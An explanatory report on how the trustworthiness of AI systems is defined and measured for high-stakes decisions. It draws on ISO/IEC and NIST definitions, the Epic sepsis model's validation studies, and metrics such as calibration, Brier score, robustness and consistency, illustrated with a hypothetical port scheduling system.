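# Measuring and engineering the trustworthiness of AI systems in high-stakes scientific and operational decisions

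## What does it mean to call an AI system trustworthy?

The trustworthiness of an artificial intelligence (AI) system is its ability to meet its stakeholders' expectations in a way that someone can check. It matters wherever people act on the system's output, as when a hospital decides which patient a nurse should see first, a port decides which ship gets a berth, or a laboratory decides whether a computed result is fit to publish. Engineers have long asked similar questions about ordinary software, mostly under the term dependability, which covers properties such as reliability and safety. Their answers are harder to apply to AI because much of an AI system's behaviour comes from data rather than from rules a programmer wrote, so nobody can tell from the code how it will handle an unfamiliar case. The data can also go out of date, so a system that did well in testing may do worse a year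 later even though nobody has changed it.

A hypothetical port authority, with figures invented for calculation, serves as an example. It has 12 berths and receives 20 ships a day. Twenty-four hours before each ship's scheduled arrival, a machine-learning model trained on records of past arrivals estimates the probability that the ship will be more than two hours late. A scheduling program uses the 20 estimates to propose a berth and a time for every ship, and a human planner accepts or changes the proposal. When a ship is late without warning, its berth sits empty while other ships wait at anchor. When a ship that the model predicted would be late arrives on time, another ship may be in its berth. Only two berths are deep enough for the largest ships, so mistakes about those ships are harder to fix.

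### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Trust is an attitude: the planner's confidence that the schedule is good, or her willingness to depend on it. Trustworthiness is a property of the system, whatever anybody feels about it. Reliance is something people do, and the planner relies on the schedule when she sends pilots and tugs where it puts them. Máté, Perez-Palacin and colleagues, in *A Conceptual Model of Operationalizable Trustworthiness for Autonomous Systems*, likewise separate trust, as a psychological state of a person, from trustworthiness, as a property of the system. (Whether anyone can trust a machine in the sense in which one trusts a friend is a separate dispute.)

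Trust is an attitude and trustworthiness is a property of the system, so the two may not match. Suppose the port's forecasts are excellent, but the planners see only a coloured bar with no reason attached and keep drawing up the berth plan by hand. The port has paid for a good system that nobody uses, and ships wait longer than they need to. Now suppose the shipping lines change their routes and the forecasts get worse, but the planners, after a good first year, still accept every proposal. They are then relying on poor forecasts. According to Máté and colleagues, how well trust follows trustworthiness depends on whether people can assess what the system is able to do; those who misjudge it may avoid it or rely on it too much. A reputation for objectivity encourages over-reliance. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) warns in its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management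 Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) that people often perceive AI systems as more objective than humans, rightly or not.

More trust would help in the first case but do harm in the second. The port needs appropriate reliance, which means using an output when it is good enough for the decision at hand and setting it aside when it is not. Trust alone does not determine whether people use an output, because a planner with ten minutes left in her shift may accept a schedule she doubts.

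Researchers do not always distinguish trust from trustworthiness. Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues (2025) reviewed 43 articles from two conferences on AI ethics and fairness in *Understanding AI Trustworthiness*, and point out that the wider literature uses "trustworthiness" both for an objective attribute of a system and for a person's perception of it. This ambiguity matters for measurement because a questionnaire that asks planners how trustworthy a schedule seems measures their trust, and would give a high score to a poor system that everyone believes.

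### The international definition

The opening definition paraphrases *Trustworthiness* (2022), a vocabulary numbered TS 5723 from the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission (ISO/IEC). It defines trustworthiness as the "ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way". An advisory group reached that wording in 2019 after gathering contributions from standards committees and looking for their common elements, according to *Trustworthiness* (2026), a progress page from ISO/IEC JTC 1, the two bodies' joint committee on information technology. The definition is so abstract because it covers all information technology, and organisations and data as well as products. A companion standard on the concepts behind it, ISO/IEC 31303, was still a draft under ballot in October 2026.

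The word "stakeholders" covers many people besides users. *トラストワージネス*, the Japanese Standards Association (JSA) edition of the same vocabulary, applies it to any person, group or organisation that can affect a decision or activity, be affected by it, or perceive itself to be affected. At the port, stakeholders include planners, shipping lines, tug crews, dock workers and residents who breathe the exhaust of waiting ships, though few of them will ever see the software.

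"Expectations" is the loosest part of the definition. The vocabulary defines "stakeholder" and "verifiable" but not "expectation", and stakeholders may expect incompatible things. For example, a large shipping line may expect priority for its biggest vessels, while a small one expects equal treatment. The definition also does not exclude expectations that are too low or that nobody has written down. According to a note to the definition, which characteristics apply, and so need verification, depends on the sector, product, data and technology. Someone therefore has to decide whose expectations count and turn them into requirements before anyone can test whether the system meets them.

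"Verifiable" means that a person or a tool can check correctness. ISO/IEC explain that this includes measurability and demonstration by objective evidence. JSA defines measurability as the possibility of assessing an attribute against a metric, which is a defined measurement method and scale. It defines objective evidence as data that support the existence or truth of something, whether from observation, measurement, a test or another source. For example, the claim "The schedule treats small shipping lines fairly" becomes verifiable if it is restated as "Over a quarter, ships of small lines wait on average no more than 30 minutes longer than ships of large ones", provided that the port records waiting times.

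The definition ends with the phrase "in a verifiable way", so a system that performs superbly does not qualify if nobody can produce evidence of its performance. Máté and colleagues accordingly divide trustworthiness into ability, which is how dependably the system does what it is meant to do, and assessability, which is the extent to which stakeholders can examine that behaviour and justify their confidence in it. They found the methods for measuring assessability less standardised than those for ability.

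### What the main lists include

To make the abstract definition testable, standards bodies and governments break trustworthiness down into dimensions, which are single properties such as accuracy or fairness. Two lists of dimensions have been especially influential. NIST names seven "characteristics" in a voluntary framework for organisations that build or use AI. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), written by the High-Level Expert Group on AI, lists seven "key requirements". The table compares the two lists by subject.

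| Subject | NIST | EU High-Level Expert Group |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, consistent performance | Valid and reliable | Technical robustness and safety |
| Avoiding danger to people, property and environment | Safe | Technical robustness and safety |
| Withstanding attack and disruption | Secure and resilient | Technical robustness and safety |
| Information about the system and its outputs | Accountable and transparent; explainable and interpretable | Transparency |
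| Responsibility for outcomes | Accountable and transparent | Accountability |
| Personal data | Privacy-enhanced | Privacy and data governance |
| Fair treatment | Fair, with harmful bias managed | Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness |
| Human control | No separate entry | Human agency and oversight |
| Effects on society and nature | No separate entry | Societal and environmental well-being |

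The European list has two headings that the American one lacks, and the American list divides technical performance more finely, but headings can exaggerate the differences. *Sampling Preferences Yields Simple Trustworthiness Scores* (Steinle, 2025) compared five such lists and found that accountability, privacy and fairness recur in many of them, while human oversight and reproducibility each appear in only one. However, the explanatory text under the European robustness heading also includes reproducibility, and NIST, in its discussion of safety, calls for the ability to shut a system down or have a human intervene.

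The lists differ more deeply in their purpose. The European guidelines set out seven requirements that a system should meet to be trustworthy, and add that it should be lawful. NIST expects trade-offs, says that the characteristics rarely all apply in every setting, and leaves metrics and thresholds to human judgement. It does treat validity and reliability as a necessary condition for the other characteristics. For example, a model that cannot predict delays is of no use to the port, even if it is fair, private and well documented.

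Neither list is the only way to divide up the subject. Máté and colleagues found schemes with as few as five characteristics and others with more than 40. Politics also influences what such lists include. According to a notice above the online version of NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023), the framework is under revision, and the White House told the agency in July 2025 to eliminate the framework's references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change. The lists are best read as reminders of what to consider, because they don't specify, for example, how accurate a port's forecasts must be.

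### The model, the system and its life cycle

All of these dimensions belong to systems, and a model is only one part of a system. At the port, the model produces 20 probabilities. The system also includes the feed of ship positions, the scheduling program, the screen, the planner and the rules about who may overrule what. NIST distinguishes the AI model from the data and input, the task and output, and the context in which people apply it. Good results for the model do not guarantee good results for the system. An accurate forecast is worthless if it reaches the planner after the pilot has boarded. Steinle makes the same point about systems for detecting computer intrusions, where even a perfect prediction loses its value after a certain time. Conversely, a mediocre model can be used safely in a system that checks its outputs and limits their effects.

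ISO/IEC's *Information technology*, the international vocabulary for AI, divides an AI system's life cycle into inception, design and development, verification and validation, deployment, operation and monitoring, continuous validation, and retirement. At inception, the port authority decides what problem to solve and whether AI is a sensible way to solve it. During design and development, engineers choose the data and train the model. Verification then checks whether the system matches its specification, and validation checks whether it meets the needs of its intended use. A model can satisfy a specification that calls for forecasts 24 hours ahead but fail validation because the port books its tugs 36 hours ahead. After deployment, staff monitor performance and repeat the validation as ships and software change. Retirement also needs planning, because somebody must still know how to allocate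 berths without the system.

The company that develops a model often does not know how its customers will use it, and the organisation that deploys it may not know how the developer measured risk. NIST warns that their metrics may not align, and that measurements made early in the life cycle may differ from later ones. It recommends that a model be verified by people who did not build it. A claim of trustworthiness is therefore incomplete without its context of use: the task, users, data, environment and consequences it covers.

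### What makes a decision high-stakes

Consequences determine how much evidence a decision calls for. NIST treats risk as a function of an event's likelihood and the magnitude of the harm if it occurs. "High-stakes" refers mainly to the harm, so a decision can be high-stakes even if it seldom goes wrong. The stakes depend on whether an error would lose money, damage health or kill people. They also depend on whether the error can be reversed, since a planner can reassign a berth but a doctor cannot undo an amputation. The time available for correction matters as well. A missed warning about a deteriorating patient may leave only minutes to act, whereas a false scientific result may do no immediate harm but mislead other researchers for years.

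These factors can differ between outputs of the same model, so the same accuracy could be ample for one decision and far too low for another. Most of the port's forecasts are low-stakes, since an idle berth costs some money and the planner can rearrange the queue by telephone. But if a wrong forecast leads the planner to put one of the largest ships in a berth with too little water, the ship may run aground and block the harbour.

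The time available to correct an error depends partly on how soon someone notices it. Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, interviewed a development lead at a firm that makes crew-planning software for airlines. He saw the most value for AI in recovering from disruptions in real time, where results show within seconds, and the least in monthly planning, where they take weeks. For some failures, learning from experience is impossible. An architect of driver-assistance systems in the same study works towards a target of 10⁻⁸ failures per hour, or one in 100 million hours. A hundred test cars driving day and night would need about 114 years to cover that many hours.

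### What practitioners mean by the word

For the study, Bosch and colleagues interviewed 18 senior practitioners in March and April 2026. The practitioners worked in fields such as telecommunications, defence, banking, energy and government, and all were introducing generative AI into software development or products. The researchers chose them for variety, partly from their own professional networks, so the answers show a range of views but are weak evidence of how common each view is.

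The interviewees in Bosch and colleagues' study largely agreed that a system is trustworthy if it performs its intended job every time, without doing anything beyond that job. A defence architect wanted small changes in the input to produce small changes in the output, and no undisclosed traffic to "some secret server". Others added security, privacy, traceability or human oversight. None of the definitions reported in this part of the study mentions fairness, perhaps because the interviewees build and manage systems and are seldom the people an unfair system would hurt.

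Generative AI fits this definition badly, because the same request can produce different answers. The crew-planning lead called the result the "8 out of 10 correct" problem. Most of the outputs are right, but nothing marks the wrong ones. At the port, a model that is right about 80% of ships would give, on average, 16 good forecasts and 4 bad ones a day. The planner could accept all 20 and build the 4 errors into the schedule, or check all 20 and do the work the model was meant to save. If errors were independent, the chance of a day with no wrong forecast would be 0.8²⁰, or about 1.2%. Real errors would cluster, since one storm delays many ships, so faultless days would be more common and bad days worse. If the model could flag six doubtful ships that included the four errors, the planner would need to check only those six.

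The interviewees dealt with the difficulty in different ways, and many of their organisations combined several. Some judge a system by its results in use, which works when feedback is quick but fails when errors go unnoticed or a single error is catastrophic. Others depend on staged testing and risk analysis. A consultant on underwater vehicles recalled that engineers had extended the autonomy of a $5 million vehicle without repeating the controlled tests, and it went off course after the third obstacle and triggered its emergency stop. Others take a statistical approach, redefining success as staying within an acceptable margin of error and watching for gradual change, though the defence architect admitted that his customers struggle to say what margin they would accept.

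The remaining approach, containment, treats the model as untrustworthy and builds protection around it. At a national digital-services organisation, about 94% of the development staff use generative AI daily, although the official rule is "zero trust". Software masks personal data before it can reach the model, and the system ties answers to documented sources. This arrangement is expensive because it can require duplicate models and separate data stores. It also protects against only some failures. Masking keeps citizens' records away from the model however badly the model behaves, but it does not help a developer find the two answers in ten that are wrong.

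## How can trustworthiness be defined for a particular use?

We can judge whether a system is trustworthy only for a specified use. The port's forecasts might be good enough for ordering tugs on a calm day but far too poor for deciding which ship may enter a deep berth in a storm. A usable definition has to specify the job, the conditions and the standard of success.

### Trust in a contract

The philosopher Katherine Hawley described trusting someone to do something as believing that she has a commitment to do it and relying on her to meet it. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2021) applies this idea to machines and calls the commitment a contract, meaning any stated behaviour, such as "flags nine late ships in ten" or "never reveals a cargo list". A model is trustworthy to a contract if it can keep it. A person trusts the model to keep the contract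 if she believes it can and accepts being vulnerable to what it does. Trust requires risk, so an experiment that asks people whether they trust a model on a trivial task measures neither trust nor trustworthiness.

Jacovi and colleagues insist that people make the contract explicit, because a vague contract obscures what a user needs to know. They imagine a yes-or-no classifier that is right half the time. If an explanation shows which kinds of cases it handles well, a user can rely on it for those cases, even though its overall accuracy has not changed. At the port, such a model might be right about nine in ten coastal ships and one in ten ocean-going ships. It would fail to meet the contract "is correct" but would meet "is correct about coastal ships" fairly well. The contract also includes its context. A medical classifier may perform well on samples like those in its training data and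 poorly on unusual ones, even though the task is worded the same way for both.

On this account, trust is warranted if the model's trustworthiness causes it. The test is whether a person's trust would change if the model's ability to keep the contract changed. A well-funded developer tends to produce both an attractive interface and a good model. A user who trusts the model because of its interface would still trust it if its predictions got worse, so her trust is unwarranted even though the model deserves it. A port could run a version of this test in a training simulator by degrading the forecasts without telling planners and seeing whether they accept fewer of them.

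A user can place unwarranted trust in a system without making a mistake. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (Baltes, Speith and colleagues, 2025), a review of how researchers use the concept of trust, reports that philosophers distinguish well-grounded trust, which matches what a system can do, from justified trust, which rests on good indications. If the vendor of a bad forecasting system forges its test reports, a careful planner who reads them has trust that is justified but not well-grounded. Her trust is also unwarranted in the causal sense, because the reports would look the same however bad the forecasts were. Better training for planners would not fix this, but an independent test might.

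### The probability that a system keeps its contract

Someone deciding whether to rely on a system also needs to know how likely it is to keep the contract. Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, defines a contract by three things: the distribution of cases the system will meet, the tasks on which to measure its behaviour, and a function that turns the results into success or failure. The contractual trustworthiness score is then

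P(success on the contract | evidence about the system's behaviour).

This is the subjective probability of whoever holds the evidence, not an accuracy figure. Suppose the port tests its model on 400 past ships and the model is right about 340 of them, or 85%. If future ships resemble these and the errors are independent, there is a more than 99% chance that the model meets a contract requiring long-run accuracy of at least 80%, and a less than 1% chance that it meets one requiring at least 90%. Errors at a real port cluster in bad weather, so the uncertainty would be larger.

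Estimating future success from past results depends mainly on the assumption that future cases resemble past ones. According to Shen, a common mistake with early medical models was to train and test them on data from hospital A and conclude that they would perform well at hospital B. The evidence supported a claim about hospital A only. The port can estimate success directly if it has plenty of data from the traffic it cares about. Otherwise, it has to infer success from tests on something else, and even a flawless test may be irrelevant. Shen therefore suggests grading each piece of evidence on whether its conclusion follows, whether it is relevant to the contract and whether people can understand it. A mathematical proof about a model may score very high for correctness but have little relevance to the contract.

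Researchers disagree about how much one needs to know about a model's inner workings to judge its trustworthiness. Jacovi and colleagues hold that trust can be warranted either by seeing that a system reasons as one thinks it should or by seeing that it behaves well. Shen argues that being able to run the system at will is enough to assess it, because a contract concerns behaviour, and points out that doctors trust electrocardiogram machines without knowing how they work. But Shen concedes that testing alone can take enormous effort, and that knowing how the system works can help when data are scarce or the contract is vague. This concession is important for rare disasters, because a port will never have 400 past cases.

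### From measurements to a level

Most uses involve several contracts at once, and someone has to combine them before anyone can act. Ferrario (2025), in *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, offers a way to do this as part of a theory of when an AI system that engineers keep retraining remains the same system. According to Ferrario, it remains the same while it keeps the same function, the same trustworthiness profile and a compatible trustworthiness level. Readers can use these concepts to combine contracts without accepting the theory of identity.

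The function is what the system predicts, recognises or generates, and from what inputs. The port's system uses ship positions and past arrivals to predict, 24 hours ahead, whether a ship will be more than two hours late. The description needs this much detail because "makes predictions" would also describe a military targeting program.

The profile lists the dimensions that matter for this function in this setting and how to measure each one. For example, Ferrario notes that detailed explanations are critical in intensive care but matter less for a spam filter. Each dimension becomes a contract, such as a requirement to keep accuracy above 90%.

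A rule then turns the measurements into a trustworthiness level. *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) formalizes this definition. A profile is a set of pairs (d₁, m₁), …, (dₙ, mₙ), where each d is a dimension and each m is the protocol for measuring it. The results at time t form a list of numbers m(t), and a rule L assigns each possible list to one of K levels. The system's level at time t is therefore T(t) = L(m(t)).

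Two dimensions of trustworthiness for the port are accuracy, the share of all forecasts that are right, and robustness, the share of storm-day forecasts that are right. Measured accuracy is 88% and robustness is 78%. All the figures here are invented, but the port could derive its cut-offs from costs in roughly this way. If it tolerates an expected loss of €1,000 per ship, and a wrong forecast at an ordinary berth costs €5,000, it can accept errors on up to 20% of ships there. At a deep berth, one wrong forecast in 100 puts a large ship aground at a cost of €20 million. A wrong forecast there therefore costs €200,000 on average, and the port can accept errors on only 0.5% of ships. Because storms are rare, the port sets a somewhat lower cut-off for storm days.

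| Level | Ordinary berths | Deep berths |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | Accuracy at least 80% and storm accuracy at least 70% | Accuracy at least 99.5% and storm accuracy at least 99% |
| Needs review | Anything in between | Anything in between |
| Unacceptable | Accuracy below 60% or storm accuracy below 50% | Accuracy below 95% or storm accuracy below 90% |
| Result for 88% and 78% | Acceptable | Unacceptable |

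The model is the same in both columns, and the level differs only because the consequences differ. The example assumes that the model is equally accurate for large ships, which the port would have to check separately.

The form of the rule matters as much as the cut-offs. A port that averaged overall accuracy and accuracy in storms would rate a model with 98% and 58% the same as one with 80% and 76%. For ordinary berths, the table accepts only the second model, which holds up in bad weather. Ferrario and Hatherley prefer steps to a smooth scale because small fluctuations within a step do not trigger a new assessment. The drawback is that chance decides the level of a model right at a cut-off. A model whose true accuracy is exactly 80% would score below 80% in about half of all tests. A port could reduce this problem by reporting Shen's probability next to the level.

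Ferrario (2026), in *A Methodology for Auditable Trustworthiness Levels in AI Lifecycle Governance*, proposes learning the rule from examples with a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that people can read. Ferrario also proposes reporting margins at the boundaries. The demonstration uses synthetic data, so it can show that the procedure works as designed, but not that a system rated "acceptable" causes less harm than one rated "needs review".

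There is no formula for choosing the dimensions or the cut-offs, and people with money at stake will disagree about them. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (Ferrario, 2026) describes a public tender for face-recognition systems at two airports. The vendor offers systems A and B, which rely on the same models and are equally accurate, but A is faster and costs much more. The authorities regard the two as the same product because passengers are queuing anyway. The vendor disagrees and cites an index of "system operational adequacy" that includes speed. Whether A is better depends on whether speed belongs in the profile, and measuring speed more precisely would not settle that. It would help to agree on the profile before the vendor names a price.

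### What clinicians, port operators and journalists asked for

One way to choose a profile is to ask the people who will use the system. THEMIS 5.0, a research project the EU began funding in October 2023, has done this in healthcare, port management and journalism. The project's official summary, CORDIS's *Human-centered Trustworthiness Optimisation in Hybrid Decision Support*, gives the number of participants as over 270 in one passage and 188 in another, both across eight countries.

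Reliable performance was everyone's main concern, but it meant different things to different professions, as Ruston McAleer and Borotis report for the project. Clinicians wanted high overall accuracy because the predictions affect patients and inform research and further decisions. Journalists worried that accuracy varies between languages, which a single overall figure would not show. Port operators emphasised robustness because they need plans that still work when conditions change.

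Port operators and clinicians also had different worries about fairness. Port operators feared that a system might favour certain vessels or companies, while clinicians wanted to be able to tell bias from genuine medical variation. If older patients fall ill more often, a sound model will flag them more often, so a gap in alert rates between age groups does not by itself show that the model is biased. In response, the project assessed accuracy overall, by group and for each individual case, and developed a fairness tool that explains disparities in words instead of giving isolated statistics.

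These findings are good evidence that one profile will not suit every profession, but weaker evidence of what each profession wants, because the published accounts come from the project itself and omit how many people held each view. The project may also have narrowed the answers. CORDIS lists transparency, safety and ethical behaviour as essential to participants, whereas the project's assessment methods cover accuracy, robustness and fairness. A software agent built by the project partner ATC asks users to rank those same three. ATC's *Towards a human-centric AI Trustworthiness Assessment Framework* acknowledges that non-technical users often struggle to understand the trade-offs and so cannot confidently set priorities. The agent therefore translates technical terms into everyday examples. A port planner can say whether she would accept more errors on calm days in return for fewer in storms,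 even though she probably can't say whether she prefers robustness to accuracy.

### The Epic sepsis model

There is direct evidence, some of it anecdotal, that a system's performance depends on where and how people use it. One person quoted in MarineLink's *Algorithm Accountability* says that in 2022 the port of Mombasa in Kenya tried a congestion-forecasting tool that its makers had calibrated on European data. The tool repeatedly underestimated how long trucks would take because it did not account for informal gate queues or border delays.

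A much better documented case comes from American hospitals. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic, a large supplier of electronic health records, built a model to warn clinicians about sepsis, using data from about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems from 2013 to 2015. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model. Epic reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

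*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, and found an AUC of 0.63. With an alert threshold in the range Epic recommended, the model raised alerts in 18% of stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had the condition. Of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, only 183 triggered an alert and had not received timely antibiotics. An alert could have made the most difference for these patients.

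Besides testing the model in a new hospital, the Michigan researchers defined sepsis by clinical criteria, which differed from the definition Epic had used during development. Epic objected that the study left out the tuning that hospitals are supposed to do before they switch the model on. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024), a later study at the same institution, illustrates the point about contracts more clearly. Over the whole hospital stay, the model ranked patients well, with an AUC of about 0.87. The AUC fell to 0.62 for predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis, and was close to chance for those made before doctors had acted on a suspicion of sepsis. The model may have been relying partly on tests and drugs that doctors ordered because they already suspected sepsis. It could recognise patients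 whom doctors were already treating for sepsis, but hospitals had bought it to warn them earlier.

Even so, a weak model can be useful in the right setting. Tarabichi, Cheng and colleagues (2022) ran a randomised trial with about 600 patients in an emergency department, where alerts from Epic's model went to both doctors and pharmacists. Patients in the alert group received antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours for the others. Epic released a second version in 2022 and, according to the health news site STAT, advised hospitals to train it on their own patients before use. The earlier results, good or bad, do not carry over to that version, so a hospital that installs it has to test its performance again on its own wards.

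### Can anyone trust a machine?

Everything so far assumes that a machine can be trustworthy. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher who sat on the European Commission's expert group, denied this. Baltes and colleagues report that shortly before the group published its guidelines, he told a newspaper that "trustworthy AI" was conceptual nonsense and that companies would use the phrase to make themselves look ethical.

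Hatherley (2020) argues in *Limits of trust in medical AI* that AI can be reliable but not trustworthy, and that the European "trustworthy AI" project would be better named "reliable AI". A thief who knows that Jane leaves home at nine every Monday relies on her to do so when he plans to burgle her house, but it would be odd to say that he trusts her. A chronically ill patient does trust the doctor who has looked after him for 15 years. Some philosophers explain the difference by motives, because the patient believes that his doctor wishes him well or takes his interests as her own. Others explain it by obligation, because trusting someone means believing that she ought to do something, not merely predicting that she will. AI meets neither condition. It has no motives, and if it misdiagnoses a patient who then dies, people blame its designers, the hospital or the supervising doctor.

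The usual reply is that justified reliance is enough. Shen treats AI as a tool, and so keeps ability and consistency as parts of trust but drops goodwill and integrity. Other philosophers keep the idea of obligation without requiring motives. Simion and Kelp, as summarised in *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt, 2026), hold that an AI system is trustworthy if it has a strong enough disposition to meet the obligations that come with its function. On that view, a sepsis model ought to warn of sepsis in much the way that a heart ought to pump blood.

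The reply succeeds for the purposes of measurement. Under the international definition, a system is trustworthy if it verifiably meets expectations, and it can do that without wishing anyone well. Much of the remaining disagreement is about the word "trustworthiness". Hatherley himself later wrote, with Ferrario, the 2026 paper that measures "trustworthiness" in the sense of correct functioning. "Reliable AI" would be an imperfect substitute, because a system can be reliable but unfair.

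But the reply covers only the relation between a user and a tool, and AI affects many people who do not use it. Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues (2025), in *Healthy distrust in AI systems*, imagine a program that estimates a person's risk of future illness and that independent agencies have certified as meeting every requirement. A health insurer then uses it to raise premiums or refuse cover. The customer has good reason to distrust this arrangement, for example because the insurer profits from overestimating risks, and a better model would not remove that reason. Shen recognizes the problem but treats it as a separate matter of trust between people, comparing it to nuclear weapons. A country may be confident that another country's missiles work and still fear how the other country will use them.

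The reply also barely addresses the person who relies on a particular output. A user may accept a correct answer after checking the evidence or because it was worded confidently, and a tally of right and wrong decisions counts both as successes. Karnatak and colleagues argue that reliance is justified only if the system also signals the limits of its competence, lets users inspect and contest its answers, and does not discount what they know. They offer these as principles and have not yet turned them into a validated measure. These conditions are also hard to meet when a nurse has seconds to respond to an alarm, and she may have to depend on checks her hospital made beforehand.

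Responsibility is the hardest part of trust to replace. Jacovi and colleagues chose the word "contract" partly because it implies that the developer owes something. A rule that maps measurements to levels does not identify who must answer when a level is wrong. Suppose a small shipping line accepts that the port's forecasts are accurate but suspects the port authority of using them to favour its biggest customers. Another accuracy test would not address that suspicion, but the port authority might address it by publishing waiting times and naming an official who must explain them and can change the schedule.

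## Which properties are measured, and how?

Once a port has agreed on a trustworthiness profile, it needs a way to measure each dimension. Formulas exist for accuracy, confidence, robustness, consistency, fairness and harm, but each leaves something out, so a port has to know what problems a system can still have despite a good score.

### Accuracy, overall and by group

Accuracy is the share of answers that are right. It is a poor measure of how well a model predicts rare events. If 4 of the port's 20 daily ships are late, a program that predicts "on time" for every ship is 80% accurate but never warns the planner of a delay. Its recall, the share of late ships that it flags, is zero. Precision is the share of flagged ships that turn out to be late. In the Michigan study, Epic's sepsis model had a recall of 33% and a precision of 12%.

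The TAID Working Group's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence (TAID)* (2025), a European Defence Agency catalogue of about 45 properties, recommends the F1 score for data in which one outcome is rare. The score is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which is about 0.18 out of 1 for the sepsis model. It weights precision and recall equally, which suits few real decisions, because a needless alert and a missed case of sepsis do different amounts of harm.

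Overall accuracy also depends mostly on the largest group. If 18 of the 20 ships are coastal, and the model is right about 95% of those but only 40% of the ocean-going ones, its overall accuracy is 89.5%. The port could not tell from that figure that the model is worse than a coin toss for the ships that need the deep berths. Measuring accuracy for each group would show this, but each result would be less certain because it is based on fewer cases.

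Accuracy usually measures only the final answer. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) count a correct answer reached by invalid reasoning as a failure, and they count it as a success when a system notices that its evidence is incomplete and hands the case to a person. An ordinary accuracy test would score the first as a success and the second as a failure.

### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

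The port's model produces probabilities, and the planner needs to know whether she can take them literally. To compute the calibration error, an analyst sorts the forecasts into bins by stated probability, usually ten of equal width. In each bin she compares the average stated probability with the share of ships that were actually late. She then averages the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more forecasts:

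calibration error = Σ (n_b / N) × |share late in bin b − average stated probability in bin b|

Here n_b is the number of forecasts in bin b, N is the total number of forecasts, and a perfect score is zero. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the harm a large error can do with a hypothetical program that reviews software changes. A team lets the program block any change if it is more than 85% confident that the change contains a bug. Only 55% of the changes it flags with 90% confidence actually contain one, so it blocks dozens of sound changes.

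A model can be perfectly calibrated and still useless, because calibration does not require it to distinguish late ships from punctual ones. Suppose 30 of 100 ships are late. A "flat" model gives every ship a 30% chance of delay, which is calibrated but doesn't show which ships will be late. A "sorting" model gives 70% to each ship that turns out late and 5% to each of the others.

| Measure | Flat model | Sorting model |
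|---|---|---|
| Calibration error (0 is best) | 0 | 0.125 |
| AUROC (1 is best) | 0.5 | 1 |
| Brier score (0 is best) | 0.21 | 0.029 |

A planner would prefer the sorting model, even though its calibration error is higher. The AUROC measures discrimination and is the same quantity as the AUC reported for the sepsis model, with tied scores counting half. It depends only on the order of the scores. If a fault divided every probability by ten, the AUROC would not change, but no probability would exceed 10%, so a planner who acts on probabilities above 50% would never act.

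The Brier score responds to both kinds of weakness. It is the average of (c − y)², where c is the stated probability and y is 1 if the ship was late and 0 if it was not. It also rewards honesty. If the true chance of delay is p and the model states c, the expected score is

p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = (c − p)² + p(1 − p),

which is lowest when c equals p. Statisticians call a measure with this property a proper scoring rule. The leftover term, p(1 − p), is the blind spot. It depends on how uncertain the event is, so a port with very regular traffic will have better Brier scores than a stormy one even if both have equally skilful models.

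For systems that carry out tasks, y indicates whether the system succeeded and c is its confidence that it did. The leftover term then depends on the success rate. A system that states the same confidence for every task gives no information about which tasks it got wrong, but its Brier score is about 0.05 if it succeeds 95% of the time and always states 95%, and 0.25 if it succeeds half the time and always states 50%.

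### Robustness as a ratio

To measure robustness, testers run the same cases under normal and altered conditions and divide one accuracy by the other:

robustness = accuracy under altered conditions ÷ normal accuracy, capped at 1.

With the earlier figures of 88% overall and 78% in storms, the port's model scores about 0.89. This ratio does not measure how well a model performs overall. A model that is right half the time in all weather scores a perfect 1, although the port's model is more accurate even in storms. Changes that cancel out may also leave the ratio unaffected. If rewording the instructions makes a system fail ten tasks it used to solve and solve ten it used to fail, its robustness is still 1.

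A robustness score applies only to the alterations that evaluators tested. The TAID Working Group defines robustness as maintaining performance "under any circumstances", which no finite set of tests could establish.

### Consistency across repeated runs

Software that uses a language model can succeed at a task on one run and fail at it on the next. This matters most for AI agents, in which a language model plans a series of steps and carries them out with tools such as a web browser or a customer database.

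Let p be the share of runs in which an agent solves a particular task. The variance of its results is p(1 − p), which reaches its maximum of ¼ when p is one half. Outcome consistency is 1 minus the variance as a share of that maximum:

1 − 4p(1 − p) = (2p − 1)²,

averaged over all tasks. Consider two imaginary agents, each given the same 100 tasks many times. Agent A always solves the same 80 and always fails the other 20. Agent B solves every task 80% of the time. Both are 80% accurate. For A, p is either 1 or 0, so every task scores 1 and the average is 1. For B, every task scores (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36.

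The chance that five runs of a randomly chosen task all succeed is 80% for A but only 33% for B. Staff who work with A can learn which tasks it fails and do those themselves, whereas B might fail at any task. But B has an advantage that the score does not reflect. Repeating runs would not improve A's accuracy, but taking the majority answer of five runs would raise B's to at least 94% if its runs fail independently and its answers are simple enough to compare.

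An agent that fails every task every time also has a consistency of 1, so the measure means little without accuracy beside it. Consistency is also not fully independent of accuracy, although Rabanser and colleagues describe their metrics that way. An agent with overall accuracy a cannot score below (2a − 1)². This minimum is 0 at 50% accuracy, 0.36 at 80% and 0.55 at 13%, so very weak agents have a higher minimum score than many more accurate ones.

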